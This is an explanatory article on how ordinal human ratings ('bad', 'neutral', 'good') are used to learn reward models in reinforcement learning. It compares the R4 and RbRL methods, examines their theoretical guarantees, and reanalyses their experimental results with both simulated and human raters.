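# Ordinal rating scales in human feedback: whether ratings track hidden return, and what inconsistent class boundaries do

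## Ratings, hidden return and class boundaries

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was in that state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

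Engineers normally write reward functions by hand, which is hard for many tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses driving in city traffic as an example, and lists plausible rewards that went wrong, such as one that led an agent to quit a game early to avoid negative scores. Sometimes the engineer lacks the information needed to write the reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot whose new owners want their things stored in particular places.

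The alternative is to learn the reward function from human ratings. The designers cut the agent's behaviour, good or bad, into trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. A person watches each trajectory as a short video clip and labels it "bad", "neutral" or "good". The designers then fit a reward model, a function that assigns a reward to each state and action, so that its outputs agree with the labels. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy using these outputs as if they were real rewards. The cycle often repeats, with the new policy supplying new clips to rate.

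White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rating-based method, RbRL, as an alternative to the more common practice of asking people which of two clips is better. Ratings let people report that two clips are both bad, whereas a comparison only lets them pick the better one.

The behavior that raters judge can be quite simple. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked volunteers to rate clips of a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward. The instructions ranked its behavior from worst to best: falling over immediately, briefly trying to stand, hopping once, and hopping several times in a row.

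### Return, classes and boundaries

Write a trajectory as $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, with $s$ for states and $a$ for actions. Its return is the total reward along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps with a reward of 10 each give a discounted sum of 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The discount factor sets how much weight the agent gives to long-term rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a factor below 1 also makes the sum converge when an episode never ends.

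Most rating-based methods suppose that the rater has a reward function too, $r^*$, even though the rater could not write it down and nobody else can observe it. The return of a trajectory under $r^*$ is its hidden return, $G^*(\tau)$. The reward model is an attempt to recover $r^*$, or something that would train the same policy, from the labels alone. (There is a mismatch of grain here. The rater gives one label to a whole clip, while the model has to assign a reward to every step in it. During fitting, the algorithm adds up the model's step rewards into a predicted return and checks that total against the label.)

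The labels are rating classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to $n-1$ (best), and $c(\tau)$ is the class a rater gives to clip $\tau$. In the simplest model, the rater divides hidden return into classes at fixed boundaries $b_1 < b_2 < \dots < b_{n-1}$. A clip goes into class $k$ when $b_k \le G^*(\tau) < b_{k+1}$, except that the bottom class has no lower limit and the top class has no upper limit.

If four clips, A, B, C and D, have hidden returns of 20, 40, 55 and 70, a lenient rater with class boundaries at 15 and 50 labels them 1, 1, 2 and 2. The labels don't show that D has a higher return than C, or how far C's return is above B's.

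That is typical of an ordinal scale, which fixes only the order of its labels. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the ways they can legitimately be renumbered. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 10 are equally good codes for "bad", "neutral" and "good". An interval scale allows only a change of unit and zero point, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so equal gaps stay equal. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a commentary from the Rasch tradition of test theory, lists rating categories among the methods that yield only ordinal scales.

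Policy training, however, also needs the distances between returns, because it maximises an average. Suppose one policy always produces clip B, and a riskier policy produces A half the time and D half the time. In hidden return the risky policy averages 45, which beats 40. A reward model that gives the four clips 20, 40, 41 and 42 has the order right but favours the wrong policy, because the risky one now averages 31. Even a correct ordering of clips therefore doesn't give a learner everything it needs, and much of the disagreement about ratings is over whether they supply even the ordering.

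### Three assumptions about one rater

Methods that learn from ratings make different assumptions about how closely a rating tracks the hidden return. The strongest assumption in use is strict class separation, which means that every trajectory in a lower class has a lower hidden return than every trajectory in a higher class.

$$c(\tau_i) < c(\tau_j) \;\Rightarrow\; G^*(\tau_i) < G^*(\tau_j)$$

Kharyal and colleagues build their method, R4, on this assumption. It always holds when the class boundaries are fixed. Conversely, any set of labels that satisfies the assumption can be reproduced by some set of fixed boundaries. Clips within a class can be in any order.

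Stochastic monotonicity is weaker and leaves room for an erratic rater. It requires only that a higher hidden return never lowers the probability that the rater puts the clip in a given class or above. For every class $k$ from 1 to $n-1$,

$$G^*(\tau_i) \le G^*(\tau_j) \;\Rightarrow\; P(c(\tau_i) \ge k) \le P(c(\tau_j) \ge k)$$

This condition comes from item response theory, the statistics of tests and questionnaires, where the hidden quantity is a person's ability or attitude rather than a clip's return. *Bayes Factors for Evaluating Latent Monotonicity in Polytomous Item Response Theory Models* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2019) counts monotonicity among the field's core assumptions. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (Tutz, 2019) uses a slightly stricter version, in which the probability must strictly rise, as the weakest of three definitions of an ordinal model. Test theorists also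 moved from exact to probabilistic order, decades ago. *Mokken scale analysis of mental health and well-being questionnaire item responses* (Stochl, Jones and Croudace, 2012) describes how Mokken's models relaxed Guttman's deterministic scaling, which "unrealistically assumes that the data are error-free".

Weaker still is the assumption that the mean rating rises with return, or at least never falls:

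$$G^*(\tau_i) \le G^*(\tau_j) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[c(\tau_i)] \le \mathbb{E}[c(\tau_j)]$$

The mean here is the average of one rater's repeated ratings of the same clip. Kharyal and colleagues rely on a similar condition in an appendix on noisy labels, where they require the mean to be strictly higher for clips that truly belong in a higher class.

For a given rater, each assumption implies the next. Suppose strict separation holds for every label the rater might give. Then two clips with equal hidden returns cannot be in different classes, because the rule would require one return to be lower than the other. A clip with a higher return also cannot be in a lower class. The class is therefore a step function of hidden return, and the probability of reaching class $k$ or above is 0 below the boundary for that class and 1 from the boundary upward. This probability never falls as hidden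 return rises, so stochastic monotonicity holds.

The step from there to the mean uses a small identity. A clip in class 2 has reached class 1 and also class 2, so its rating is just a count of the classes above 0 that it has reached. Averaging the count gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c(\tau)] = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} P(c(\tau) \ge k)$$

If no term on the right falls as hidden return rises, the sum cannot fall either. The identity is also useful in practice. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for chatbots on users' reactions, sorted into four ordered classes. They score each response by adding up such probabilities.

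The implications do not run backwards. Let the lenient rater's upper boundary wander, so that on any one rating it is equally likely to lie at 35, 50 or 65. The chance of a 2 is then zero for A, one third for B, two thirds for C, and certainty for D. Stochastic monotonicity holds. Yet if the boundary moves independently from clip to clip, then in one session out of nine B gets a 2 while C gets a 1, and strict separation fails. (The wandering even does some good. Over many ratings the means come out at 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, which tells all four clips apart, something the steady boundary could never do.)

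The mean rating can rise with hidden return even when stochastic monotonicity fails, though this case is stranger. Suppose a rater labels a flashy, clumsy clip 0 half the time and 2 half the time, and labels a steadier clip with a slightly higher hidden return 1 nine times out of ten and 2 otherwise. The means are 1.0 and 1.1, in the right order, although the chance of a 2 has dropped from 50% to 10%. If the top class is coded as 10 instead of 2, which an ordinal scale permits, the means become 5.0 and 1.9, and the order flips. Tutz objects to defining order through averages because a mean is meaningful only if the distances between the labels are. Stochastic monotonicity avoids this problem because renumbering the labels without changing their order cannot affect whether it holds.

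A single mislabelled trajectory can disprove strict class separation, but not the other two assumptions, which are about probabilities and averages. If the lenient rater mistakenly gives D a 1, then D is in a lower class than C despite having a higher hidden return, which breaks the rule. Showing that a probability or a mean really falls takes repeated ratings. Some mistakes also go unnoticed. If the rater gives B a 2 by mistake, the labels are 1, 2, 2, 2, the same as a steady boundary at 30 would produce.

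In practice nobody can look up $G^*$, but showing a rater the same clip twice can still reveal a failure of strict separation. If the rater's reward function hasn't changed, the clip has the same hidden return both times, so putting it in two different classes violates strict separation, whatever that return is.

### Two raters

So far there has been only one rater. Add a strict rater with the same reward function and boundaries at 50 and 80.

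| Clip | Hidden return | Lenient rater (15, 50) | Strict rater (50, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 55 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 2 | 1 |

Both raters satisfy strict separation, agree about every clip's value, and split the clips in the same place. But suppose the lenient rater labels C, the strict rater labels D, and the designers pool the labels. C gets a 2 and D gets a 1, so a learner that treats the classes as comparable will wrongly rank C above D. It will also wrongly rank A above B if the lenient rater gives A a 1 and the strict rater gives B a 0, even though neither rater has made a mistake.

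How much damage this does depends on which rater labels which clips. If both raters label every clip, the mean ratings are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which never fall as hidden return rises, and the pooled ratings are still stochastically monotone. If a coin toss decides which rater labels each clip, the probabilities are still in order, but any one dataset has a one in four chance of containing the reversal of C and D. If the strict rater regularly gets the better clips, even the mean ratings can fall as hidden return rises.

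White and colleagues expect different people to use the classes in significantly different proportions. Kharyal and colleagues let their eight volunteers choose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 classes. The researchers fitted a separate reward model for each person, so they did not pool ratings from different people.

### Five views, three questions

Researchers disagree about how to use labels like these. R4 takes the classes as an exact order, while RbRL treats a rating as a noisy crossing of a boundary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also takes the second view, applying ordered thresholds to judgements of how much better one chatbot response is than another. Others treat ratings as numbers and fit them by regression, which *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines with the classification used in RbRL. More sceptical researchers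 would trust only comparisons, because a person's class boundaries don't affect which of C and D they judge better when they see the two side by side. The most radical doubt is that ratings may not follow a hidden return, or sum of step-by-step rewards, at all. Metz and colleagues concede that a true reward function might not exist where the only standard is subjective and possibly inconsistent taste.

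Which of these views is right depends largely on three empirical questions: whether a rater keeps the same boundaries from the first clip to the last, whether different raters put them in the same places, and, when boundaries move or differ, how much error this causes in the learned reward and the resulting policy.

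## The view that ratings give an exact order

Someone who labels one clip "bad" and another "good" presumably thinks the second is better. R4 needs little more than this order from a rating. It ignores how much better the second clip is and where "bad" stops and "neutral" starts. A rater can be harsh or generous, and can use the classes as unevenly as they like, as long as they never put a worse clip in a higher class.

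Kharyal and colleagues present this as an improvement on RbRL, which needs a numerical boundary between neighbouring classes and pulls the predicted returns in each class towards its midpoint. R4 needs no boundary values and does not constrain the spacing of returns within a class. If two clips are both "good", the model fits the labels equally well whether it gives them returns of 55 and 56 or 55 and 500. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* also criticises RbRL-style training because its loss penalises a wrong class without regard to the order of the classes.

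The classes can change during training, too. Merging neighbours is safe under strict separation. If every "terrible" clip is worse than every "bad" one, and every "bad" one is worse than every "neutral" one, then a merged "terrible or bad" class still lies wholly below "neutral". Adding a class at the top is safe as long as the clips in it beat everything in the old top class. (Splitting an old class is harder, because someone has to rate its clips again.)

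Kharyal and colleagues connect this flexibility to response shift, the tendency of people to recalibrate their standards over time. That seems an awkward argument for R4, because if a rater becomes stricter, a clip they called "good" last week may be worse than one they call "neutral" today. Adding classes doesn't correct this reversed order, and merging "good" and "neutral" removes it only by discarding the distinction between them.

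The assumption also produces many comparisons from few labels, because it turns every pair of clips from different classes into a comparison without asking a rater to make it. A hundred clips spread evenly over four classes contain 3,750 such pairs. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, converted R4's human ratings in this way and got an average of 9,900 pairs per rater for one task and 5,700 for another. However, the pairs aren't independent. Each of the hundred clips appears in 75 of the 3,750 pairs, so one misjudged clip can make many comparisons wrong.

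### From classes to a reward model

R4 starts from a set of labelled clips, grouped by class. At each training step it draws one clip at random from every class, so with three classes it gets one "bad", one "neutral" and one "good" clip. It then ranks the clips by the returns the reward model predicts, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest.

Since the draw contains exactly one clip per class, strict separation implies that a correct model's ranks equal the class numbers. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two:

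$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{(\hat R_0 - c_0)^2 + (\hat R_1 - c_1)^2 + \dots + (\hat R_{n-1} - c_{n-1})^2}{n}$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is the rank of clip $i$ in the draw, counting from 0, and $c_i$ is its class. In an example from Kharyal and colleagues, three clips have classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. It has the "good" clip on top but has put the "bad" clip above the "neutral" one. The loss is

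$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Swapping the two lower clips would bring the loss to 0. If the model had instead swapped the "bad" and "good" clips, the loss would have been 8/3, four times as large.

Ordinary ranks are useless for training a neural network, though. The network learns by small changes to its parameters, and a small change in a predicted return usually leaves every rank exactly where it was. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which vary continuously with the returns. A setting called the regularization strength controls how soft they are. With two clips and a strength of 1, returns that differ by 0.4 get ranks of 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0 and 1. The loss is then 0.09 even though the order is right, and the model can lower it by moving the two returns further apart. Once they differ by 1 or more, the ranks are exact and the loss is 0. (If the two returns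 are in the wrong order by more than 1, the ranks are exact and wrong, and small changes again make no difference.)

So in practice R4 needs a gap as well as the right order. This is probably a minor requirement, since a model can usually widen all its gaps at once by scaling up its rewards. Someone still has to choose the strength, which somewhat weakens the claim that R4 eliminates hyperparameters. Results don't seem very sensitive to this choice. On a simulated balancing task, 83% of the training runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 produced a successful policy.

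Each update uses 64 draws, because a single draw can give a biased training signal. Each draw takes a clip from every class, so a class with five clips counts as much as a class with fifty. This helps when raters use their classes unevenly, but a mistake in a rare class also comes up more often.

### The assumptions and the guarantee

R4's main theoretical result is about which reward functions reach the lowest possible loss. It starts from three assumptions:

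- **Assumption 1.** A deterministic hidden reward function, $r^*$, generates the true returns of the clips.
- **Assumption 2.** The rater's classes divide up the range of hidden returns, and each clip goes into the class that contains its return. The classes can have any widths.
- **Assumption 3.** $r^*$ is one of the functions that the reward model is able to represent.

Assumption 2 is that the rater's class boundaries are fixed, which implies strict class separation. Kharyal and colleagues treat the first two assumptions as part of the problem formulation and the third as a standard requirement. They also assume that the ranking step gives exact ranks, but relax this fourth assumption later.

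Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of labelled clips and $G_\theta$ for the return under a candidate reward function $r_\theta$. The candidates worth finding are those that put every pair of clips from different classes in the right order:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r_\theta : c(\tau_i) < c(\tau_j) \Rightarrow G_\theta(\tau_i) < G_\theta(\tau_j) \ \text{ for all } \tau_i, \tau_j \in \mathcal{D} \,\}$$

Proposition 1 is that $r^*$ always minimises R4's loss but does not always minimise RbRL's. Ranking a draw by hidden return reproduces the classes, so the R4 loss under $r^*$ is 0. For RbRL, Kharyal and colleagues give a counterexample in which $r^*$ puts every clip slightly above the midpoint of its class. A model can then get a lower loss than $r^*$ by shifting the returns to the midpoints.

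Theorem 1 is stronger. The functions that minimise R4's loss are exactly the members of $\mathcal{R}$.

If a function is in $\mathcal{R}$, then in any draw its returns are in class order, so its ranks equal the classes and its loss is 0. Conversely, $r^*$ has a loss of 0, so any other minimiser must also have a loss of 0 on every possible draw. Any two clips from different classes appear together in some draw, so the minimiser must order them correctly.

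### What "complete and minimal" promises

Kharyal and colleagues sum up Theorem 1 by calling the solution set "complete and minimal", meaning that it contains every reward function consistent with the labels and no others. In a lay summary, they describe this as a guarantee that "no valid solution is missed or wrongly included".

"Valid" here means consistent with the labels, which doesn't guarantee correctness. Suppose clips A, B, C and D again have hidden returns of 20, 40, 55 and 70, and a rater puts A and B in the lower of two classes and C and D in the higher. Four of the 24 possible orders fit these labels. One of the four wrongly places A above B and C above D, yet R4's loss for it is still 0. The solution set also includes the reward model that gave the four clips 20, 40, 41 and 42, which got the whole order right but still favoured the wrong policy.

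More classes reveal more of the order, but even sorting 100 clips into 12 classes doesn't determine the order of the eight or so clips within each class, or the distances between any of the clips.

There is a further freedom that can matter a lot. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the order of equally long clips, so their ratings can't distinguish the two reward functions. The resulting policies may be very different if the agent can end an episode early. A robot that loses a point at every step may do best to fall over at once, while one that gains a point at every step has a reason to stay upright. (Comparisons between equally long clips have the same blind spot.)

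Theorem 1 also covers only the labelled clips. A policy in training will visit states that appear in none of them, and the rewards there depend on which member of $\mathcal{R}$ reward learning finds. That depends on the network's design and starting weights, and on additions such as the penalty on large rewards that Kharyal and colleagues used when feedback arrived during training. They also describe a penalty on high predicted rewards for states and actions outside the dataset, but did not use it.

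The guarantee is not unique to ratings. Calarina Muslimani, an author of the R4 paper, and colleagues prove the same equivalence for Soft-TAC, a loss that learns from comparisons, provided that the comparisons contain no errors and the model can represent at least one function that fits them all. A plain count of misordered pairs would also have this property, since it is zero exactly when every pair is in order. Theorem 1 is a useful check that minimising R4's loss is equivalent to matching the order of the labels, but it provides no evidence that the labels match the order of the hidden return, because Assumption 2 assumes they do.

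Assumption 2 fails if a rater puts the same clip in two different classes. No reward function can fit both labels, so $\mathcal{R}$ is empty and the lowest possible loss is above 0. Training still produces a reward model, but Theorem 1 no longer describes it.

The choice of squared error makes no difference when a perfect fit exists, but without one it affects which compromise the model learns. Squared error counts confusing "bad" with "good" as four times as serious as confusing neighbouring classes, which assumes distances between classes that an ordinal scale doesn't provide.

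Mistakes that contradict nothing are harder to notice. If the rater puts D in the lower class by accident, a flexible reward model can simply learn that C is better than D. Its loss is 0 and $\mathcal{R}$ is not empty, but $r^*$ is no longer in it. (Kharyal and colleagues analyse and test random label errors separately.)

### When the ranks are only approximate

Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to soft ranks that are slightly off. Suppose every soft rank is within $\epsilon$ of the true rank. Then, for more than two classes, the reward functions with a loss of at most $\epsilon^2$ are exactly the members of $\mathcal{R}$, as long as

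$$0 \le \epsilon < \frac{\sqrt{2n} - 2}{n - 2}$$

With four classes the limit is $(\sqrt{8} - 2)/2 \approx 0.414$. The formula comes from the mistake that adds the least loss, which is for a reward function to swap two neighbouring clips. Each clip is then off by a full rank, and ranking error can offset at most $\epsilon$ of that, so the loss is at least $2(1-\epsilon)^2/n$. For $n = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$ this is 0.18, just above the permitted 0.16, so the threshold still excludes the bad function. The limit falls as the number of classes grows, to about 0.31 for ten.

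No continuous ranking method can meet this condition as literally stated. Kharyal and colleagues require the error bound to hold for any set of returns, and the bound is below one half whenever there are more than two classes. As one clip's predicted return passes another's, its true rank jumps by 1 while its soft rank barely changes, so the soft rank must be wrong by about a half or more on at least one side of the crossing. Theorem 2 can therefore apply only to reward functions that keep the returns of different clips far enough apart.

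Kharyal and colleagues give an example in which soft ranks are usually exact, but it uses random numbers between 0 and 10 and a regularization strength of 0.01, whereas their experiments use a strength of 1. This is probably more of a weakness in the theorem than in the method, since training tends to widen the gaps between the numbers being ranked.

### Simulated raters

In most of R4's experiments, the rater is a program that computes each clip's return from the task's built-in reward function and picks the class using fixed thresholds. Assumption 2 is therefore true by construction, and these experiments measure how well R4 uses an exact order.

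In the simplest tests, which are offline, the researchers collected all the ratings before training the policy. They gave R4 and RbRL the same rated clips, with equal numbers from each class, and trained each method five times. Reacher is a jointed arm that moves its tip to a target, Inverted Double Pendulum is a cart that balances two linked poles, and Half Cheetah is a two-legged runner. The first two tasks used four classes and the third used six. The last column compares the area under the learning curve, which reflects both how fast a method learns and how good its final policy is.

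| Task | R4, final return | RbRL, final return | p, final return | p, area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 has the better average in all six comparisons. Three of the differences pass the usual 0.05 threshold, the same three that Kharyal and colleagues report as significant: final return on Reacher, and area under the curve on the other two tasks. With five runs per method and no correction for making six tests, this is decent but not overwhelming evidence that R4 is better than RbRL when the labels are perfect. When Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of classes on Reacher, R4 did about equally well throughout, while RbRL's results depended heavily on the number.

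The online experiments are more ambitious. Here the simulated rater labels short clips while the policy is still learning. The opponents are RbRL and three methods that learn from comparisons, called PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. Every method gets the same budget, counted in ratings or in comparisons, so the comparison methods require the rater to look at twice as many clips. These are the mean final returns:

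| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the highest average in five of the six tasks. The results are most lopsided on humanoid-stand, where the other four methods learned almost nothing. R4 and RbRL are close on the two quadruped tasks.

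Kharyal and colleagues compare R4 with four other methods in each task, so they lower the significance threshold to 0.0125. They report that R4 reached significantly higher final returns than all four methods in four tasks, and learned significantly faster than all four in three. The p-values in their appendix match the first count but not the second. For area under the curve, which measures learning speed, R4 beats all four methods at that threshold only on humanoid-stand.

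The first count is also doubtful. The p-values for final return match a t-test with about 50 values per method, but each method had only five runs. Presumably the test treated several measurements from the end of each run as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. On walker-walk, the appendix gives p = 0.005 for R4's lead over QPA. With five values per method and the same averages and spreads, p would be about 0.4.

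The simulated rater also gave R4 very fine-grained labels, in some tasks using 17 classes for the first 40 ratings and 10 afterwards. A label with 17 possible values can carry about four bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. This is an advantage of ratings if people can sort clips that finely without mistakes, as a program with fixed thresholds does.

R4 also had its own feedback schedule and way of choosing clips to rate, while the methods it was compared with used their default settings. These differences don't seem to explain the results. The other methods did no better, and sometimes worse, with R4's schedule and clip selection, and R4 did about as well without them in two of the three tasks where Kharyal and colleagues tested this.

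### Does R4 recover the order?

Final returns are an indirect test of a method that is supposed to get the order right. A more direct one is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which measures how far two sources agree about which trajectory in each pair is better. It has the form

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

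where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two agree, $Q$ is the number on which they disagree, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs that are tied for one source only. The score runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a score of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a score of 0 is what guessing would give.

Kharyal and colleagues compared each learned reward function with the built-in one, using trajectories from training:

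| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| cheetah-run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| humanoid-stand | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

R4 leads on two tasks but is well behind all three comparison methods on cheetah-run, where it orders roughly 80% of pairs correctly and PEBBLE roughly 94%. This is odd for a method built on order, especially since the simulated rater's order was perfect. Even more oddly, R4 trained the best policy on that task, with a final return of 748 against PEBBLE's 464.

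One possible explanation is that the methods were trained on different trajectories, and some sets are easier to order than others. Another is that the accuracy of the overall order is a poor measure of how useful a reward function is for training a policy. A reward function can misorder many mediocre trajectories and still clearly identify the best ones. If the second explanation is right, exact order matters less to R4's success than the theory suggests.

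### Human raters

Nothing guarantees that people's ratings satisfy Assumption 2. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, the eight volunteers rated Reacher and Hopper, the one-legged robot, on scales they chose themselves, and each reward model learned from 100 ratings from one volunteer. The resulting policies reached a higher average final return with R4 than with RbRL on both Reacher (−27.7 versus −44.6) and Hopper (1,410 versus 724). The volunteers found the rating task easy and not stressful.

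R4's margin on Reacher was about 17 points with human ratings, close to the 19 points it had with simulated ratings. Both methods did somewhat worse with human ratings, as expected, but R4's performance didn't drop sharply.

Muslimani and colleagues' results are a useful comparison because they trained on ratings from the same public dataset, after converting them into pairs. They fitted a separate reward model for each person. A standard comparison loss gave final returns of −30.6 on Reacher and 991 on Hopper, while Soft-TAC gave −23.3 and 1,011. Policies trained on the true reward reached −3.5 and 2,540. Small gaps between the studies' results mean little because their set-ups differ.

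Still, both comparison losses did better than the RbRL figures in R4's study, and Soft-TAC slightly outperformed R4 on Reacher. This suggests that much of R4's advantage over RbRL comes from using the order of the classes, and less of it from using squared ranks. R4's better result on Hopper favours its loss, though that result is still only a little over half of what the true reward achieves.

A pilot study for R4 suggests that people do not keep the classes separate. Five raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, rated Reacher clips. When Kharyal and colleagues plotted the built-in return of the clips in each class, the classes overlapped substantially. The researchers take this as a sign that R4 copes with biased and inconsistent raters, and the pilot partly supports them, since R4 outperformed RbRL there too.

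But the overlap has two possible sources. The raters may have been inconsistent. Or they may have been perfectly consistent about something slightly different from the built-in reward, such as how smoothly the arm moved, in which case strict separation could hold exactly for their own hidden return. Repeated ratings of the same clips would help to tell the two apart. (The pilot raters could also skip clips. If they skipped the borderline ones, their remaining labels would look cleaner than a full set.)

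A good policy is weak evidence for strict separation, because R4 can succeed either when the ratings have an exact order or when a mostly correct order is enough for tasks like these. Each reward model in the human study learned from one person's ratings, so one participant's class 3 did not have to mean the same as another's. According to the notes released with the ratings, each annotator used their own scale, and comparing the raw numbers across people may be inappropriate without some adjustment.

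## The view that ratings are noisy crossings of boundaries

In an ordered-response model, a rater's impression of a clip is the clip's hidden return plus random noise, and the label depends on which class boundaries that impression exceeds. A clip whose return is far from every boundary nearly always gets the same label, while one near a boundary may get the label on either side. A rater can therefore give the same clip a 1 today and a 2 tomorrow, which R4's central assumption rules out.

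The noise can be in the rater's impression or in the boundaries. Raising the impression by 5 points has the same effect on a label as lowering every boundary by 5 points, so a rater who misjudges clips and a rater whose standards vary are equivalent in the model.

### The cumulative model

The standard version gives the probability that a clip reaches class $k$ or above:

$$P(c(\tau) \ge k) = F\!\left(\frac{G^*(\tau) - b_k}{s}\right)$$

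Here $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the scale of the noise. $F$ is usually the logistic curve, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which equals one half at $u = 0$. A clip whose hidden return lies on a boundary therefore has an even chance of crossing it. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a 1980 paper by the statistician Peter McCullagh for this kind of regression. In test theory, the same formula is known as Samejima's graded response model, which Tutz uses as an illustration.

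The lenient rater has boundaries at 15 and 50. If the noise has a scale of 10, clip B, with a hidden return of 40, has a $\sigma(2.5) = 0.924$ chance of reaching at least class 1 and a $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ chance of reaching class 2. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each label. The same calculation works for clip C, which has a hidden return of 55.

| Clip | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 |
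|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.6% | 65.5% | 26.9% |
| C | 1.8% | 36.0% | 62.2% |

If the noise is independent for each clip, C gets the higher label about 48% of the time, the two tie about 40% of the time, and B wrongly gets the higher label about 11% of the time. Those wrong orderings are just errors for R4, but here they carry information. The log-odds of a rating of 2 (the logarithm of the chance of a 2 divided by the chance of any other rating) are −1 for B and 0.5 for C. The difference of 1.5 is the 15-point gap in hidden return divided by the noise scale. With enough labels, a learner could recover how far apart the clips are as well as their order.

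The main attraction of this view is that it yields distances, which policy training needs. But a different assumed noise curve $F$ would turn the same label frequencies into different distances. A person's noise may not be logistic, and it may not be equally large for good and bad clips. A rater with no noise would reveal distances only through the positions of the boundaries.

### How RbRL computes the probability of a label

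RbRL, the method of White and colleagues, uses this idea with a different formula. At each training step it does the following:

1. The algorithm computes the reward model's predicted return for every rated clip.
2. The algorithm rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the rescaled return $x$.
3. It places boundaries $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$ so that as many clips fall between $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ as the rater put in class $i$.
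4. It computes the probability $Q_i$ that the rater would put the clip in class $i$:

$$Q_i(x) = \frac{e^{-k(x - B_i)(x - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} e^{-k(x - B_j)(x - B_{j+1})}}$$

5. It adjusts the reward model to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum over clips of $-\log Q_c(x)$, where $c$ is the label the rater actually gave.

For the third step, suppose a rater called 60 clips out of 100 "bad", 30 "neutral" and 10 "good". The lower boundary goes halfway between the 60th and 61st predicted returns, counting from the lowest, and the upper one goes halfway between the 90th and 91st. A harsher rater would automatically get higher boundaries. The boundaries also move during training, because the predicted returns change.

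Kharyal and colleagues list the boundaries among the hyperparameters that R4 eliminates. That seems a little unfair to the original method, which computes the boundaries from the labels. Someone does have to choose $k$, which White and colleagues describe as modelling the noisiness of the labels. A higher $k$ means less noise.

### The squared term cancels

The formula looks like a collection of bell curves, one for each class, since each exponent is a downward parabola with its peak at the middle of the class. Multiplying it out shows something simpler:

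$$-k(x - B_i)(x - B_{i+1}) = -kx^2 + k(B_i + B_{i+1})x - kB_iB_{i+1}$$

The term $-kx^2$ is the same for every class. It appears in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains in each exponent is a straight line in $x$, and subtracting the line for one class from the line for the next gives

$$\log\frac{Q_{i+1}(x)}{Q_i(x)} = k\,(B_{i+2} - B_i)\,(x - B_{i+1})$$

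Two neighbouring classes are equally likely when the predicted return is on the boundary between them. Above the boundary the higher class is more likely, and the odds change faster when $k$ is large or the two classes are wide.

Statisticians know this as an adjacent-category model. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) lists it as one of three basic types of ordinal model, along with cumulative models and sequential models, which treat a rating as a series of steps. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) gives the general adjacent-category model a separate slope for each pair of neighbouring classes, which makes it equivalent to multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for classes with no order. RbRL's slopes are equal only if every pair of neighbouring classes has the same combined width, as when all classes are equally wide. Even when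 its slopes differ, RbRL is still an ordinal model, because they cannot be negative. Tutz makes the same point about a test-theory model by Bock, which is usually treated as a model for unordered categories but becomes ordinal when its slope parameters are in order.

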